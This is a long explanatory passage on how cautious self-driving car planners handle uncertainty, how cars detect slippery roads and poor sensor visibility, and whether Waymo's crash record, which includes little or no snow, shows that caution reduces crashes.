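| Planner | Completed | Collided | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No allowance for uncertainty | 78.4% | 5.6% | 5.0 s |
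| Fixed CVaR margin | 86.7% | 0.5% | 7.9 s |
| Probing, without the adaptive margin | 88.2% | 2.1% | 6.2 s |
| Probing and adaptive margin | 92.9% | 0.9% | 5.6 s |

The fixed margin prevented about nine in ten of the collisions but made the manoeuvre 58% slower. The adaptive margin kept most of that benefit and added only 12% to the time. It had more collisions than the fixed margin, so relaxing the caution may have reduced safety somewhat. The 0.9% is based on at most about 26 collisions, so the difference could also be partly chance.

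The full method had fewer collisions than planners from other research groups, which the researchers rebuilt for the same simulator. In 500 merges, it crashed in 1.2% of runs and the next-best planner in 1.4%, a difference of one crash, but the next-best planner was half a second faster. A planner with a CVaR term that assumed fixed uncertainty crashed in 3.2% of merges, so a CVaR term alone doesn't make a planner safe.

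Chang and colleagues relax caution in a cruder way that may be easier to run in real time. Their system uses the basic filter by default and switches to the CVaR filter when the clearance has shrunk too fast in at least a set number of the last five steps. In the hardest test, the two versions succeeded in 94% and 96% of runs, close to the 98% achieved when the CVaR filter was always on. They passed pedestrians at 7 to 8 metres instead of 11, and each step took about 25 milliseconds. In a further set of runs, the CVaR filter was active about 1 to 3% of the time.

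All these methods depend on how accurately the car estimates its own uncertainty. Ham and Ahn's best method did well with the motorcycle because the perception software reported high uncertainty, which it might not do for every unfamiliar object.

In *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, Chang and Ahmed (2026) compare planned and actual clearances in a set of past drives and record how much the planner overestimated its clearance in each. To get a guarantee that holds 90% of the time, they find a correction large enough to cover slightly more than 90% of those errors and subtract it from the clearance in each new plan. The guarantee holds even if the prediction model is poor, though a poor model needs a larger correction.

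In 300 recorded driving sessions, the correction was 1.43 metres when the planner used a single prediction and 0.03 metres when it used CVaR. After the correction, 87% of plans had a clearance of at least zero with CVaR, compared with 69% with a single prediction. In 93 to 97% of the test drives, the true clearance was at least as large as the stated clearance.

The guarantee depends on new drives resembling past ones, so a correction calculated from dry autumn roads would be of little use in the first snowfall. Engineers would need enough winter drives to calculate a separate correction, and those are the hardest to collect in large numbers.

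### Research planners and working robotaxis

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulation or recorded traffic. Fang and colleagues also tested their controller on a real 1:5 scale vehicle. It got the vehicle past box-shaped obstacles, while an ordinary controller hit one. The vehicle's top speed was 1.5 metres per second, about walking pace.

The tests of pedestrians, merging, red lights and stationary obstacles varied what other people did, how noisy the sensors were, or how familiar the obstacle was. None varied friction or weather. The same mathematics would apply to an uncertain friction coefficient, but grip affects every braking and steering command at once, so success with an unpredictable pedestrian doesn't show that a method would work on ice. Fang and colleagues do cite a 2025 controller by Chen, Sun and colleagues that is designed for uncertain grip between tyre and road,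 but they remark that such methods are often too conservative because they overestimate the possible error.

These papers also don't show how commercial robotaxis choose their speed. Meng and colleagues used driving data released by Waymo, but that doesn't mean Waymo's cars use the group's planner. Waymo's account of its winter software describes how the car behaves but not the scoring rule behind that behaviour. The published formulas of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety don't specify which braking values a manufacturer enters.

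Watching a car slow down in snow doesn't show how its software chose the speed, because a planner that minimises CVaR and a simple rule that caps speed when grip is low could produce the same speed on the same road. Their speeds would differ when the car is unsure about the surface, since the simple rule uses a single friction estimate and ignores how uncertain it is.

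## How does the car know that the road is slippery or its view is poor?

No instrument on a self-driving car directly measures the grip of the road ahead. The car's software can work out the grip under its own tyres, but only when they are pushing fairly hard against the road. It has to infer the grip further ahead from how the surface looks, the weather and reports from other cars. It must judge separately how far its sensors can see, because a road can be icy in clear air or have good grip in fog.

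### What the tyres reveal

A tyre brakes or drives the car by slipping slightly. If a car is moving at 50 km/h and the tread of a braking wheel at 49 km/h, the slip is 2%. As the driver or software brakes harder, slip and braking force rise together until the force peaks at the friction coefficient times the load on the wheel. Software can calculate slip from the wheel speeds and force from the car's deceleration, so it can find the friction coefficient once the force stops rising.

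Before that point, the software can determine only that the grip is at least what the car is using. Braking gently, at 1 metre per second squared, takes about a seventh of the grip on dry asphalt and half of it on packed snow, so the car slows normally on both. On ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1, the same braking needs slightly more grip than is available, so the wheels begin to slide. Cruising at a steady speed takes much less force, so a car can travel a long way on ice without the software detecting the low grip. A cautious car is at a disadvantage here because gentle driving produces few measurements of grip.

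Some engineers have tried to estimate friction from the slight tyre slip that occurs in ordinary driving, since slip may grow faster with force on some surfaces than on others. But the measurements are noisy, and tyre temperature, wear and pressure also affect slip.

*Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (Ojala, 2026) tested live friction estimates and a method that maps friction after the drive. The mapping method uses only moments when slip exceeded 15%, calculates friction from the tyre forces at those moments, and fits a smooth curve between them. The table below shows how the methods performed in a simulated drive over patches of different friction. The last column shows how often the true value fell within one standard deviation of the estimate, which should happen about 68% of the time.

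| Method | Average error in μ | True value within stated range |
|---|---|---|
| Live, using all data | 0.26–0.29 | 8–38% |
| Live, ignoring data when slip is too small to measure | 0.10–0.14 | 88–90% |
| Mapped after the drive | 0.05 | 75% |

An error of 0.1 in the estimated friction coefficient matters far more on snow than on asphalt. If software estimates the coefficient of packed snow at 0.3 when it is actually 0.2, it will underestimate the braking distance from 50 km/h by 16 metres. On dry asphalt, the same overestimate makes the predicted distance less than 2 metres too short.

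The live methods that used all the data also gave uncertainty ranges that were much too narrow, so a planner that allows for uncertainty would get little protection from them. The simulated car accelerated, braked and steered sharply to make friction measurable, and Ojala expects the mapping to be less accurate in natural driving.

### Detecting snow while cruising

A machine-learning system can look for subtler patterns. In *Binary Road Surface Classification Using Machine Learning on Production Vehicle Signals*, Hariharan, Basiri and Singh (2026) trained two classifiers on about 10 hours of driving on snow and ice and 20 hours on dry or damp roads. Both used signals from sensors that ordinary cars already have, such as those for wheel speed, torque and acceleration. One classifier used four features engineers chose, such as how quickly slip was changing, and the other learned its own features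 from the raw signals.

The first classifier correctly identified 92% of the snow and ice samples and wrongly labelled about 2% of the grippy samples as slippery. The second correctly identified 89% and wrongly labelled about 1%. If only 1% of a car's driving were on slippery roads, about two thirds of the first classifier's alarms would be false, although averaging over successive samples should remove many of them.

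Hariharan and colleagues also expect the averaging to cause a delay of around three seconds. At 50 km/h a car covers 42 metres in that time, so it could cross a short icy bridge before the warning came.

The accuracy figures are probably optimistic. The samples overlapped in time, and the researchers split them at random between training and test data, so nearly identical moments from one drive could end up in both. The researchers also left out wet roads, slush and changes of surface. The results looked promising on complete drives that the classifiers hadn't seen, but the researchers gave no error rates for those drives.

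According to Hariharan and colleagues, automatic emergency braking in cars already on the road usually assumes dry-road friction to avoid unnecessary braking. On dry asphalt, a car doing 50 km/h can stop for a stationary car if it starts braking 14 metres away. If it starts braking at the same distance on packed snow, it will hit the other car at about 42 km/h.

### Looking further ahead

To slow down before a slippery patch, the car has to identify it from a distance. Its software can recognise snow in camera images by its brightness and texture. Infrared sensors shine light on the road and compare how much comes back at different wavelengths, since ice and water absorb those wavelengths differently. The strength of a lidar reflection also depends on the surface.

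All of these identify a type of surface, so the software still has to convert a label such as "snow" into a friction value. The conversion is imprecise because grip on the same snow depends heavily on the tyres.

Black ice is especially hard to spot because the dark asphalt shows through it. In a camera image, it looks much like water. An infrared sensor can in principle tell the two apart, but a beam aimed far down the road meets the surface at a shallow angle, and smooth ice reflects most of it away from the car. The sensor therefore works best on the road just in front of the bumper, where a warning gives the car the least time to respond.

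Weather data can help a car anticipate ice it can't see. If rain has fallen and the temperature has since dropped below freezing, the car can slow down for a bridge that merely looks wet. But forecasts cover wide areas and weather stations measure small patches, so both may miss ice on a particular stretch of road. In Fort Worth, a crew checking the interstate for moisture found none 45 minutes before the pile-up.

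A car can also warn the cars behind it. Ojala proposes that cars share friction maps of the roads they have driven, so that others can plan for slippery stretches. These maps don't protect the first car to reach a slippery stretch. Neumeister and Pape (2019), in *Automated Vehicles and Adverse Weather*, cite this limitation and the suggestion that roadside sensors could cover places known to be dangerous.

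Shared friction values are also specific to the car that measured them. A car on summer tyres would overestimate its grip on snow or ice if it relied on a figure from a car on Nordic tyres. A robotaxi company can largely avoid this by fitting its whole fleet with the same tyres, though it would still have to allow for wear.

Each method has different weaknesses, so Hariharan and colleagues recommend running several at once and judging confidence by how well they agree. If the camera classifies the road as wet but the weather data suggest ice, the planner can treat the grip as uncertain and slow down.

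### What bad weather does to the sensors

Cameras have much the same trouble as human eyes. Fog reduces contrast, low sun causes glare, and water or dirt on the lens blurs the image. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works in the dark, but falling snow and fog scatter its beams. Neumeister and Pape cite reports of lidar systems classifying snowflakes or a water-filled pothole as obstacles. Spray from a lorry can cause similar false detections.

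Radar waves are much longer than light waves and travel better through rain and snow, but they give a coarser image. Radar can often track the car ahead in a snowstorm, but it can't detect painted lane markings in any weather.

Snow on the ground can hide the lane markings that many cars use to work out their position. A car with lidar can instead compare its surroundings with a detailed map of trees, signs and other fixed objects, but snowbanks and ploughed heaps can make the roadside differ from the map. Even an exact position may not be enough, because drivers in snow tend to follow existing wheel tracks, which may not line up with the lanes.

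Ice or dirt on a sensor can be worse than snow in the air, so developers fit heaters, wipers and washers. Combining sensor types also helps, as long as the same storm doesn't disable all of them.

### Track tests in Ohio and Minnesota

In March 2018 and January 2019, Neumeister and Pape's team tested five production cars at a proving ground in East Liberty, Ohio. The FHWA, the US highway agency, sponsored the tests. The cars had driver assistance, which steers and controls speed but needs a person to watch the road. All five used cameras, and four also had radar.

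Light snow in the air caused little trouble, but ice on the sensors was a problem. None of the cars tested could keep to its lane with any ice over the camera. Ice over the radar generally stopped them from following another vehicle, although one managed it at low speed using its camera. Even slush on part of a heated radar sensor interfered with adaptive cruise control.

In artificial rain, one car repeatedly braked hard as it approached the sprinklers, as though something had stopped in front of it. Another lost track of the car ahead and sped up by almost 5 mph before detecting it again. These are opposite errors, so changing how readily the software accepts a detection can reduce one but make the other more common.

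One car kept a shorter gap when salt brine covered its sensors. At 30 mph (48 km/h), its closest distance to the car ahead averaged 15 metres, compared with 19 in clear conditions. Its headway fell from about 1.4 to 1.1 seconds, whereas a cautious driver would have dropped back. There were only three runs with brine at that speed. The other car tested this way kept its usual distance or slightly more.

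Snow on the road affected two cars differently. One indicated that it had found the lane lines in four of seven runs when snow fully covered them, but in only one of nine when the snow was patchy. The other found them in six of seven runs in each condition.

In *Automated Vehicles and Adverse Weather Phase 3*, Boyapati, Eddy and Seitz describe a later round of tests that included a more advanced car. One of the two cars in the winter tests was a production model with eight cameras, a forward radar and ultrasonic sensors. The other was a prototype with lidar, radar, two cameras and a detailed map. The prototype could monitor the road itself but still needed a person to take over if it failed.

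| Task | Camera-based car | Lidar-and-map prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping to a snowy lane with wheel ruts | Struggled to find the lane and engage steering | Stayed in lane |
| Changing lanes on the same surface | Failed | Sometimes lost its position |
| Crossing or turning at a junction | Strayed from its lane in all winter conditions | Sometimes lost its position in snow when turning left |
| Keeping to an icy lane | Did well | Did well |
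| Stopping for a dummy car on ice | Detected it and stopped | Not tested |

The camera-based car did well on ice, presumably because the markings were still visible. This was therefore a good result for lane detection but little evidence of caution. The team was testing perception and, except in the stopped-car runs, avoided speeds that would challenge the tyres' grip.

*Equip Automated Vehicles with Redundant Driving Automation System Components for Enhanced Safety* (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2024), a summary of these tests, advised developers to consider lidar over cameras for winter driving. Tests of two vehicles are weak evidence for that advice. The prototype also had a map and a programmed route, so we can't tell from the tests how much of its advantage came from the lidar. The tests give better support for backup sensors, because each car failed in situations where a different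 source of information might have helped.

The Minnesota trials used a 2021 Chrysler Pacifica minivan that a university had equipped for automated driving. Researchers took it onto freeways with varying amounts of snow, and a person drove whenever snow covered the markings. University of Minnesota's *Autonomous vehicles* reports that lane detection worsened significantly even when snow only partly hid the lines. Rajesh Rajamani, who led the work, said this would make automated control very challenging even in light snow. Ploughing and traffic often clear the wheel tracks but leave the lines buried, so one proposed remedy was to have crews clear the lines too.

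The Ohio and Minnesota vehicles are several years old, and only the Ohio prototype combined lidar with a detailed map, as robotaxis commonly do. The results show how sensors fail, but not how often a current robotaxi would fail in the same conditions.

### Waymo's winter system

In October 2025, Waymo described a system that combines several of these methods. Cameras, lidar and radar cover the car's surroundings, and heaters and an automatic cleaning system keep the sensors clear. The software adapts the car's driving to snow, slush or ice using what the car sees, what it "feels" (presumably wheel slip or something similar), and how other road users behave.

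Each Waymo car also acts as a "mobile weather station" and shares its observations with the rest of the fleet in that city. If one car slips on an untreated bridge, the next could therefore approach the bridge more slowly, although Waymo doesn't say how quickly the information spreads or how precise it is.

By then Waymo had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow, in places like upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula. It also used closed tracks to practise losing traction on ice, and simulation to practise driving in rare storms. The snow mileage was small compared with the more than 100 million driverless miles the company had covered overall.

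The design addresses the main weaknesses of the older test cars, but Waymo published no error rates. Its account doesn't show how often the software mistakes ice for a wet road, or how far ahead it can distinguish the two.

### The Tesla investigation

Despite its name, Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" is a driver-assistance system, and it uses only cameras to detect the road and other traffic. Tesla requires drivers to stay attentive and intervene when necessary, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*. Tesla began removing radar in mid-2021 and added software to detect when the cameras' performance had deteriorated.

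NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, opened an investigation in October 2024 into how Tesla's FSD system responds to poor visibility. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system either didn't detect that conditions such as glare or airborne dust had impaired its view, or gave no warning until just before impact. Tesla's responses to the agency revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which the system also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

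Tesla told NHTSA that an updated version of its detection software might have affected the outcome in three of the nine crashes. The agency believes that limits in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. The nine crashes don't give a crash rate, because the count may be incomplete and there is no figure for miles driven in poor visibility.

In March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can precede a recall. The case now covers 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million, according to S&P Global's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*. No closure or recall had been reported by early December.

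In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent in July, NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view and how long after that it alerts the driver. The agency also asks why a 2024 update changed one warning from red to yellow and removed its chime, and whether updates meant to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility made the system miss more real hazards. The letter cites a post in which Tesla wrote that the system "can drive in whiteout conditions".

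The contrast between Tesla and Waymo seems to favour using several kinds of sensor, but the evidence is uneven because Waymo's comes from the company's own description of its winter system's design and Tesla's from a regulator's account of crashes. The Tesla crashes also involved a human supervisor who may not have realised that the cameras' view had become poor.

### Recognising a loss of sight

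A blocked camera may detect no cars ahead, just as a working camera may on an empty road. If the planner treats the two cases alike, it will not slow down when the camera is blocked. Perception software therefore has to report how far away it could have detected a vehicle, as well as whether it found one.

An error in that distance can make an otherwise cautious policy unsafe. Suppose a car is driving on packed snow and its software assumes a clear view of 100 metres, but fog hides stopped vehicles until they are 50 metres away. With a one-second reaction time, the planner would allow about 65 km/h, and the car would hit a stopped vehicle at about 50 km/h even if its braking calculation were perfect.

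Software can check the car's view by comparing sensors. If radar tracks a vehicle that the camera has missed, the camera's view may be poor. Software can also check whether the camera detects objects that are on the map. If the map shows a road sign 80 metres ahead and the camera detects it only at 40, the view is probably shorter than the distance used to plan the car's driving. These checks need a second sensor or a reliable map, which is another reason to have both.

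In a supervised car, the system has to warn early enough for the driver to look up, understand the problem and brake. A driverless car has to slow down by itself, and reach a minimal risk condition if its view becomes too poor to continue. Developers can test this by gradually covering or fogging the sensors on a closed track and measuring how far the car travels before it begins to slow.

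## Do cautious self-driving cars crash less, and does the record cover snow?

Waymo's driverless cars crash far less often than people driving in the same cities, but those cities get almost no snow. Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares their crashes per million miles with the human benchmark, regardless of fault.

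| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

Waymo (2026) announced these results on 24 September. An earlier release from Waymo (2026), covering 220 million miles, had nearly identical percentages. The serious-injury figure is based on about three crashes, compared with the nearly 60 that human drivers would have had. The company doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

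### How the human benchmark works

The benchmark uses police crash reports and official estimates of how far people drive in each county. Waymo's researchers keep only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, then divide the number of crashed vehicles by the miles driven.

They count vehicles because the average crash involves 1.8 of them. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Comparing Waymo's cars with the rate of one crash in 200 miles would make them look twice as dangerous as they are.

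Crash rates also vary within a city, and Waymo's cars spend more time in some districts than others. The researchers therefore weight the human crash rate in each small area by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. Suppose people crash four times per million miles downtown and once in the suburbs, and Waymo does 80% of its driving downtown. The benchmark is then 3.4 crashes per million miles. (These figures are invented.)

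The injury benchmark includes a correction for crashes that people don't report to police. NHTSA estimates that these make up 32% of injury crashes, while Waymo has to report every alleged injury. The correction raises the human injury rate by about 47%. Without it, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. The serious-injury and airbag benchmarks have no such correction.

Both sides of the comparison exclude freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little. The results therefore provide no evidence about high-speed pile-ups like the one in Fort Worth.

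Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, since police data don't count untouched vehicles either. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* describes one such case. By Waymo's account, its car slowed and moved slightly left within its lane because of a stopped truck ahead. An SUV driver in the next lane jerked the wheel and ran into the opposite kerb. If cautious cars often startle other drivers like this, the comparison won't include the resulting crashes.

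### Independent checks

The road-safety institute IIHS made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers read the descriptions of 977 incidents that self-driving companies had reported to the government between July 2021 and December 2024, and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This avoids estimating how many human crashes go unreported, but it relies on the researchers' judgement.

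Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. Their crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same urban areas, and their injury-crash rate was 81% lower. Only Waymo published enough mileage data for this calculation, so the result can't be extended to other companies.

The choice of human benchmark matters most in San Francisco. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers, while the rates calculated by Teoh and colleagues imply 76% fewer. For crashes of all severities, they found only a 35% reduction. Waymo's injury-crash rate for human drivers in San Francisco is more than three times theirs, even without its correction for unreported crashes.

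Much of the gap probably comes from geography. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo's cars, which then drove mostly in the city, with people driving across a wider region that includes Oakland. Waymo's weighting should give a fairer comparison if its cars drive more on dangerous streets. Still, a benchmark that can change this much is a good reason not to treat any single percentage as exact.

Empty cars are another complication because they have nobody inside to injure. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes involved an empty car. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined 167 driverless crashes from several companies and found that someone was injured in 44% of those with an occupied car and 14% of those with an empty one.

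If Waymo's cars had always carried passengers, and their crashes had injured people as often as those of the occupied cars in Jang's sample, the reduction in injury crashes would shrink from 82% to about 72%. Also dropping the correction for unreported crashes would lower it to 59%. The calculation is rough because Jang's sample covers other companies and earlier years, but it suggests that the two objections together don't remove the benefit.

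Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by 82% too. That seems a good answer to the objection about empty cars.

Companies write their own crash descriptions, which is a harder problem to get around. Jang used a language model to classify the descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the self-driving car had hit the other vehicle, but the model reached that conclusion from the description in only 7. At least 18% of the descriptions of crashes in which an airbag deployed didn't mention the airbag. Teoh and colleagues took airbag deployments from a separate field in the data, but other omissions could have led them to discard crashes they should have counted.

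In its June release, Waymo quoted Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the University of Michigan's transportation institute, who called the methods careful and said that consistent results across cities strengthen the conclusions.

An older study was less favourable. In *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (*Nature Communications*, 2024), Abdel-Aty and Ding compared 2,100 crashes of automated vehicles with 35,113 crashes of human-driven ones. According to Jang, they found automated vehicles less likely to crash in most matched situations, but 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk and about twice as likely when turning.

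Their sample mixed self-driving cars with cars that had only driver assistance, so it is weak evidence about today's robotaxis. The turning result fits poorly with Waymo's later record at intersections. The IIHS study doesn't test the dawn and dusk result, because it grouped those hours with daylight.

### Which crashes disappear?

Caution should prevent some types of crash more than others. The table shows how many injury crashes human drivers would have had over Waymo's 271.3 million miles and how many Waymo's cars had.

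| Type of injury crash | Humans, expected | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Lateral, such as a sideswipe | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary, after another crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

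Intersections account for the largest share of the improvement. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type*, had already found a 96% reduction at intersections over 56.7 million miles, with a confidence interval from 87% to 99%.

Drivers at an intersection have to decide whether to enter on a late yellow light or turn across a gap in oncoming traffic. In Jang's data, the share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. When two vehicles going straight on crossing roads collided, the self-driving car had already stopped in 20% of cases, compared with 0.4% for human-driven vehicles. The car may have been waiting for the other vehicle to pass, which would suggest caution, or it may have braked to a stop before the impact, which would suggest quick reactions.

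Waymo's cars have almost no single-vehicle crashes. Eric Teoh, who led the IIHS study, said that they "have never run off the road into trees", according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). Careful speeds would help prevent such crashes, but so would a driver who is never drunk or asleep.

Front-to-rear crashes fell much less and now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of the human benchmark. A car can keep its distance from the vehicle ahead but has little control over how closely the one behind follows. Teoh and colleagues therefore separated two-vehicle front-to-rear crashes by which vehicle hit the other. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead twice, compared with about 22 times expected for human drivers, a 91% reduction. Other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 13 times, also compared with about 22 expected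 for human drivers. This 40% reduction could be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from a 65% reduction to a 3% increase.

Jang found the same imbalance across companies. In the more serious front-to-rear crashes, self-driving cars hit the vehicle ahead 0.12 times for every time another vehicle hit them from behind, compared with 1 for human drivers. Jang warns that abrupt braking could lower this ratio by causing more drivers to run into the self-driving car. That is unlikely to explain the imbalance for Waymo's cars, because the IIHS rates show that other drivers didn't hit them more often than usual. Waymo's cars do seem to be good at not hitting the vehicle in front.

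### How much of the gain comes from caution?

A person who was always sober and watching the road would also avoid many of these crashes. IIHS earlier estimated that cars would avoid 33% of crashes if they saw better than people and were never impaired but took the same risks. Teoh and colleagues observed a 68% reduction. If the two figures were comparable, better sensing and constant alertness would explain about half of the reduction, and more careful choices, better prediction and better control would have to explain the rest.

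The comparison is rough because the earlier estimate comes from older and generally more serious crashes. It also doesn't separate the effect of caution from the effects of prediction and control. Still, a reduction twice as large as the estimate makes it unlikely that Waymo's cars drive just like sober, attentive people with ordinary habits.

A direct comparison with attentive drivers would be better. But Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for people who match NIEON, its model of an attentive driver, because nobody knows how many miles people drive attentively. A driver may be attentive for one mile and read a text message during the next.

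Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each human driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, probably in large part because it doesn't speed, run red lights or drive drunk. When it replaced the driver who had to respond, it avoided 82% of the crashes. This shows that it can often prevent a crash after someone else has created the danger, by reacting quickly or by already having left some room. Both results come from the company's own simulations.

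Swiss Re, a reinsurer, worked with Waymo to compare liability claims over about 25 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers overall. Compared with people driving recent models, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so having newer cars explains little of the difference. But people in new cars also get distracted and drive too fast, so these figures can't separate the effects of attention and caution either.

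The clearest evidence of caution would come from comparing the cars' speed and following distance on ordinary trips with those of human drivers in the same traffic. Federal crash reports only give the car's speed just before the crash. Teoh told Claims Journal that, as far as IIHS knows, Waymo's cars don't speed, and Waymo says it designs them to follow the speed limit. Obeying the limit is a form of caution, but on ice a car may have to drive far below it.

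A fleet could almost never hit the car ahead in Phoenix while keeping gaps that would be dangerous in Denver, so we can't infer the length of the gaps from how rarely such collisions happen. If two cars are travelling at 50 km/h on dry asphalt and can brake equally hard, a rear car that responds in half a second needs a gap of only 7 metres. On a snowy road where the front car has twice as much grip, the same rear car may need 31 metres.

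One early result suggests that Waymo's gaps suited the roads it drove on. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covered 6.1 million miles with trained people at the wheel, and used simulation to estimate what would have happened if they hadn't intervened. A Waymo ran into the vehicle ahead only once, in a simulated crash where another driver cut in and immediately braked, which can happen even to a car that keeps a generous gap.

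### The missing winter

Waymo says the cities in its comparison don't have appreciable snowfall, so neither its data nor the human benchmark includes snow. Adding Denver to the comparison won't solve this problem by itself, because the official mileage figures are annual averages and don't show how far people drove on snowy days.

Rain is the nearest substitute for snow, but the record has little useful evidence about it. In the IIHS study, 3% of Waymo's crashes and 5% of human crashes happened on wet roads. Waymo had only 64 crashes, so two were on wet roads, where the human percentage would predict about three. Teoh and colleagues also had no figures for how many miles either group drove on wet roads.

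Waymo has tested its cars over tens of thousands of miles in snow but hasn't said how many were driverless. Its Denver service could add many more snow miles. Chuang (2026), in *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon"*, reports that the company began testing there in September 2025 and had dozens of cars in the city by August 2026. During testing, some cars had a person in the driver's seat and others were empty. Blyn (2026), in *Driverless Waymo taxis now available for booking in Denver*, reports that public rides began on 1 September 2026, two months after Waymo's latest crash figures end.

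Nashville, the coldest city Waymo had served until then, gets less than five inches of snow a year, according to TNW, about a tenth of what Denver gets. Waymo has said it will set guidelines, based on local conditions, for when its cars operate. If those guidelines keep the cars parked whenever snow covers the road, a Denver winter could produce little evidence about how safely they drive on snow.

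Detroit may provide a second test. Waymo began driverless testing downtown in October 2026 (Kast and Grainer, *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit*, 2026), and Tesla plans to bring its camera-only robotaxis to the area (WJR, *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?*, 2026). If both fleets run through the same winter and both companies publish their mileage in snow, the results could show how much Waymo's extra sensors help. Waymo has also tested in Novi, Michigan, and in Buffalo, New York, and plans to open a service in Munich in late 2027.

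### How many snowy miles would be enough?

The distance needed to show that a machine is safer in snow depends on how often people crash in snow and how much safer the machine is. If the risk on snow and ice is 2.5 times as high, as the Norwegian meta-analysis found, human drivers would have about 9.4 injury crashes per million snowy miles, compared with the benchmark of 3.77 per million miles.

If crashes are independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count for a given average. The table uses this distribution to find how far a machine would have to drive to have at least an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant improvement at the usual 95% confidence level.

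| True reduction in injury crashes | Crashes expected from humans | Snowy miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 82% | 7 or 8 | 0.8 million |
| 50% | 25 | 2.7 million |
| 20% | 190 | 20 million |

If Waymo's cars have as large a safety advantage in snow as in the conditions they drive in now, less than a million snowy miles should be enough to show it. A smaller advantage would take far more miles to detect. Human drivers would average about half an injury crash over 50,000 snowy miles, so a test of that length with no injury crashes would be almost no evidence that the cars are safer.

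Suppose a city has 50 robotaxis, each driving 150 miles a day on 30 snowy days a year. They would cover 225,000 snowy miles each winter and need about four winters to show an 82% reduction, or 12 to show a 50% one. Ten times as many cars could show the larger reduction in half a winter. (The fleet size, daily distance and number of snowy days are all invented.)

Serious injuries are much rarer. If the human rate stayed at 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles in snow, confirming a 95% reduction would take about 18 million snowy miles, and confirming a 50% reduction would take about 120 million. Counting minor collisions would take fewer miles, but people often don't report them, so the human rate would be unreliable.

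All these calculations assume a known human crash rate in snow, but estimates of that rate differ widely, and more robotaxi driving wouldn't show which is right. Qiu and Nixon's review suggests that snow raises the injury rate by 75%, while the Finnish estimate is more than nine times the dry-road risk. A machine with six injury crashes per million snowy miles would be 9% safer than people by the first estimate and at least 82% safer by the second.

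Researchers could instead measure how often human drivers crash in the same snow. They would need hourly traffic counts on the streets the robotaxis use, records of when snow covered those streets, and the time and place of each crash. They would also need to know when the company took its cars off the road, so they could exclude those hours from the human crash rate.

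## What does caution cost, and who decides how much is enough?

A cautious car delays its passengers, who get a safer ride in return. It also delays the drivers behind it and sometimes an ambulance, and the people in those vehicles have no say in how the car drives. Some kinds of caution can also cause crashes.

### Being hit from behind

Suppose two cars are doing 50 km/h on dry asphalt, one second apart, and the second driver glances at a phone and takes two seconds to react. If the first car brakes as hard as its tyres allow, it has almost stopped before the second driver touches the pedal, and the second car hits it at nearly 50 km/h. If the first car slows at 2 m/s² instead, the second driver can still stop in time by braking at about 3 m/s². The crash therefore depends on both the glance and the hard braking.

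Crash reports include some clear cases of unexpected braking. In December 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, after drivers had run into Cruise cars that braked hard. In 2024 it opened another into Amazon's Zoox, after two motorcyclists rear-ended Zoox cars that had braked suddenly. Both companies eventually recalled cars and changed the software.

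Driver inattention better explains many other crashes. Kai Williams of the newsletter Understanding AI read the reports of Waymo's more serious crashes from part of 2025, and in more than half of them the Waymo wasn't moving. Sudden braking doesn't explain why a driver would hit a car that has been waiting at a red light.

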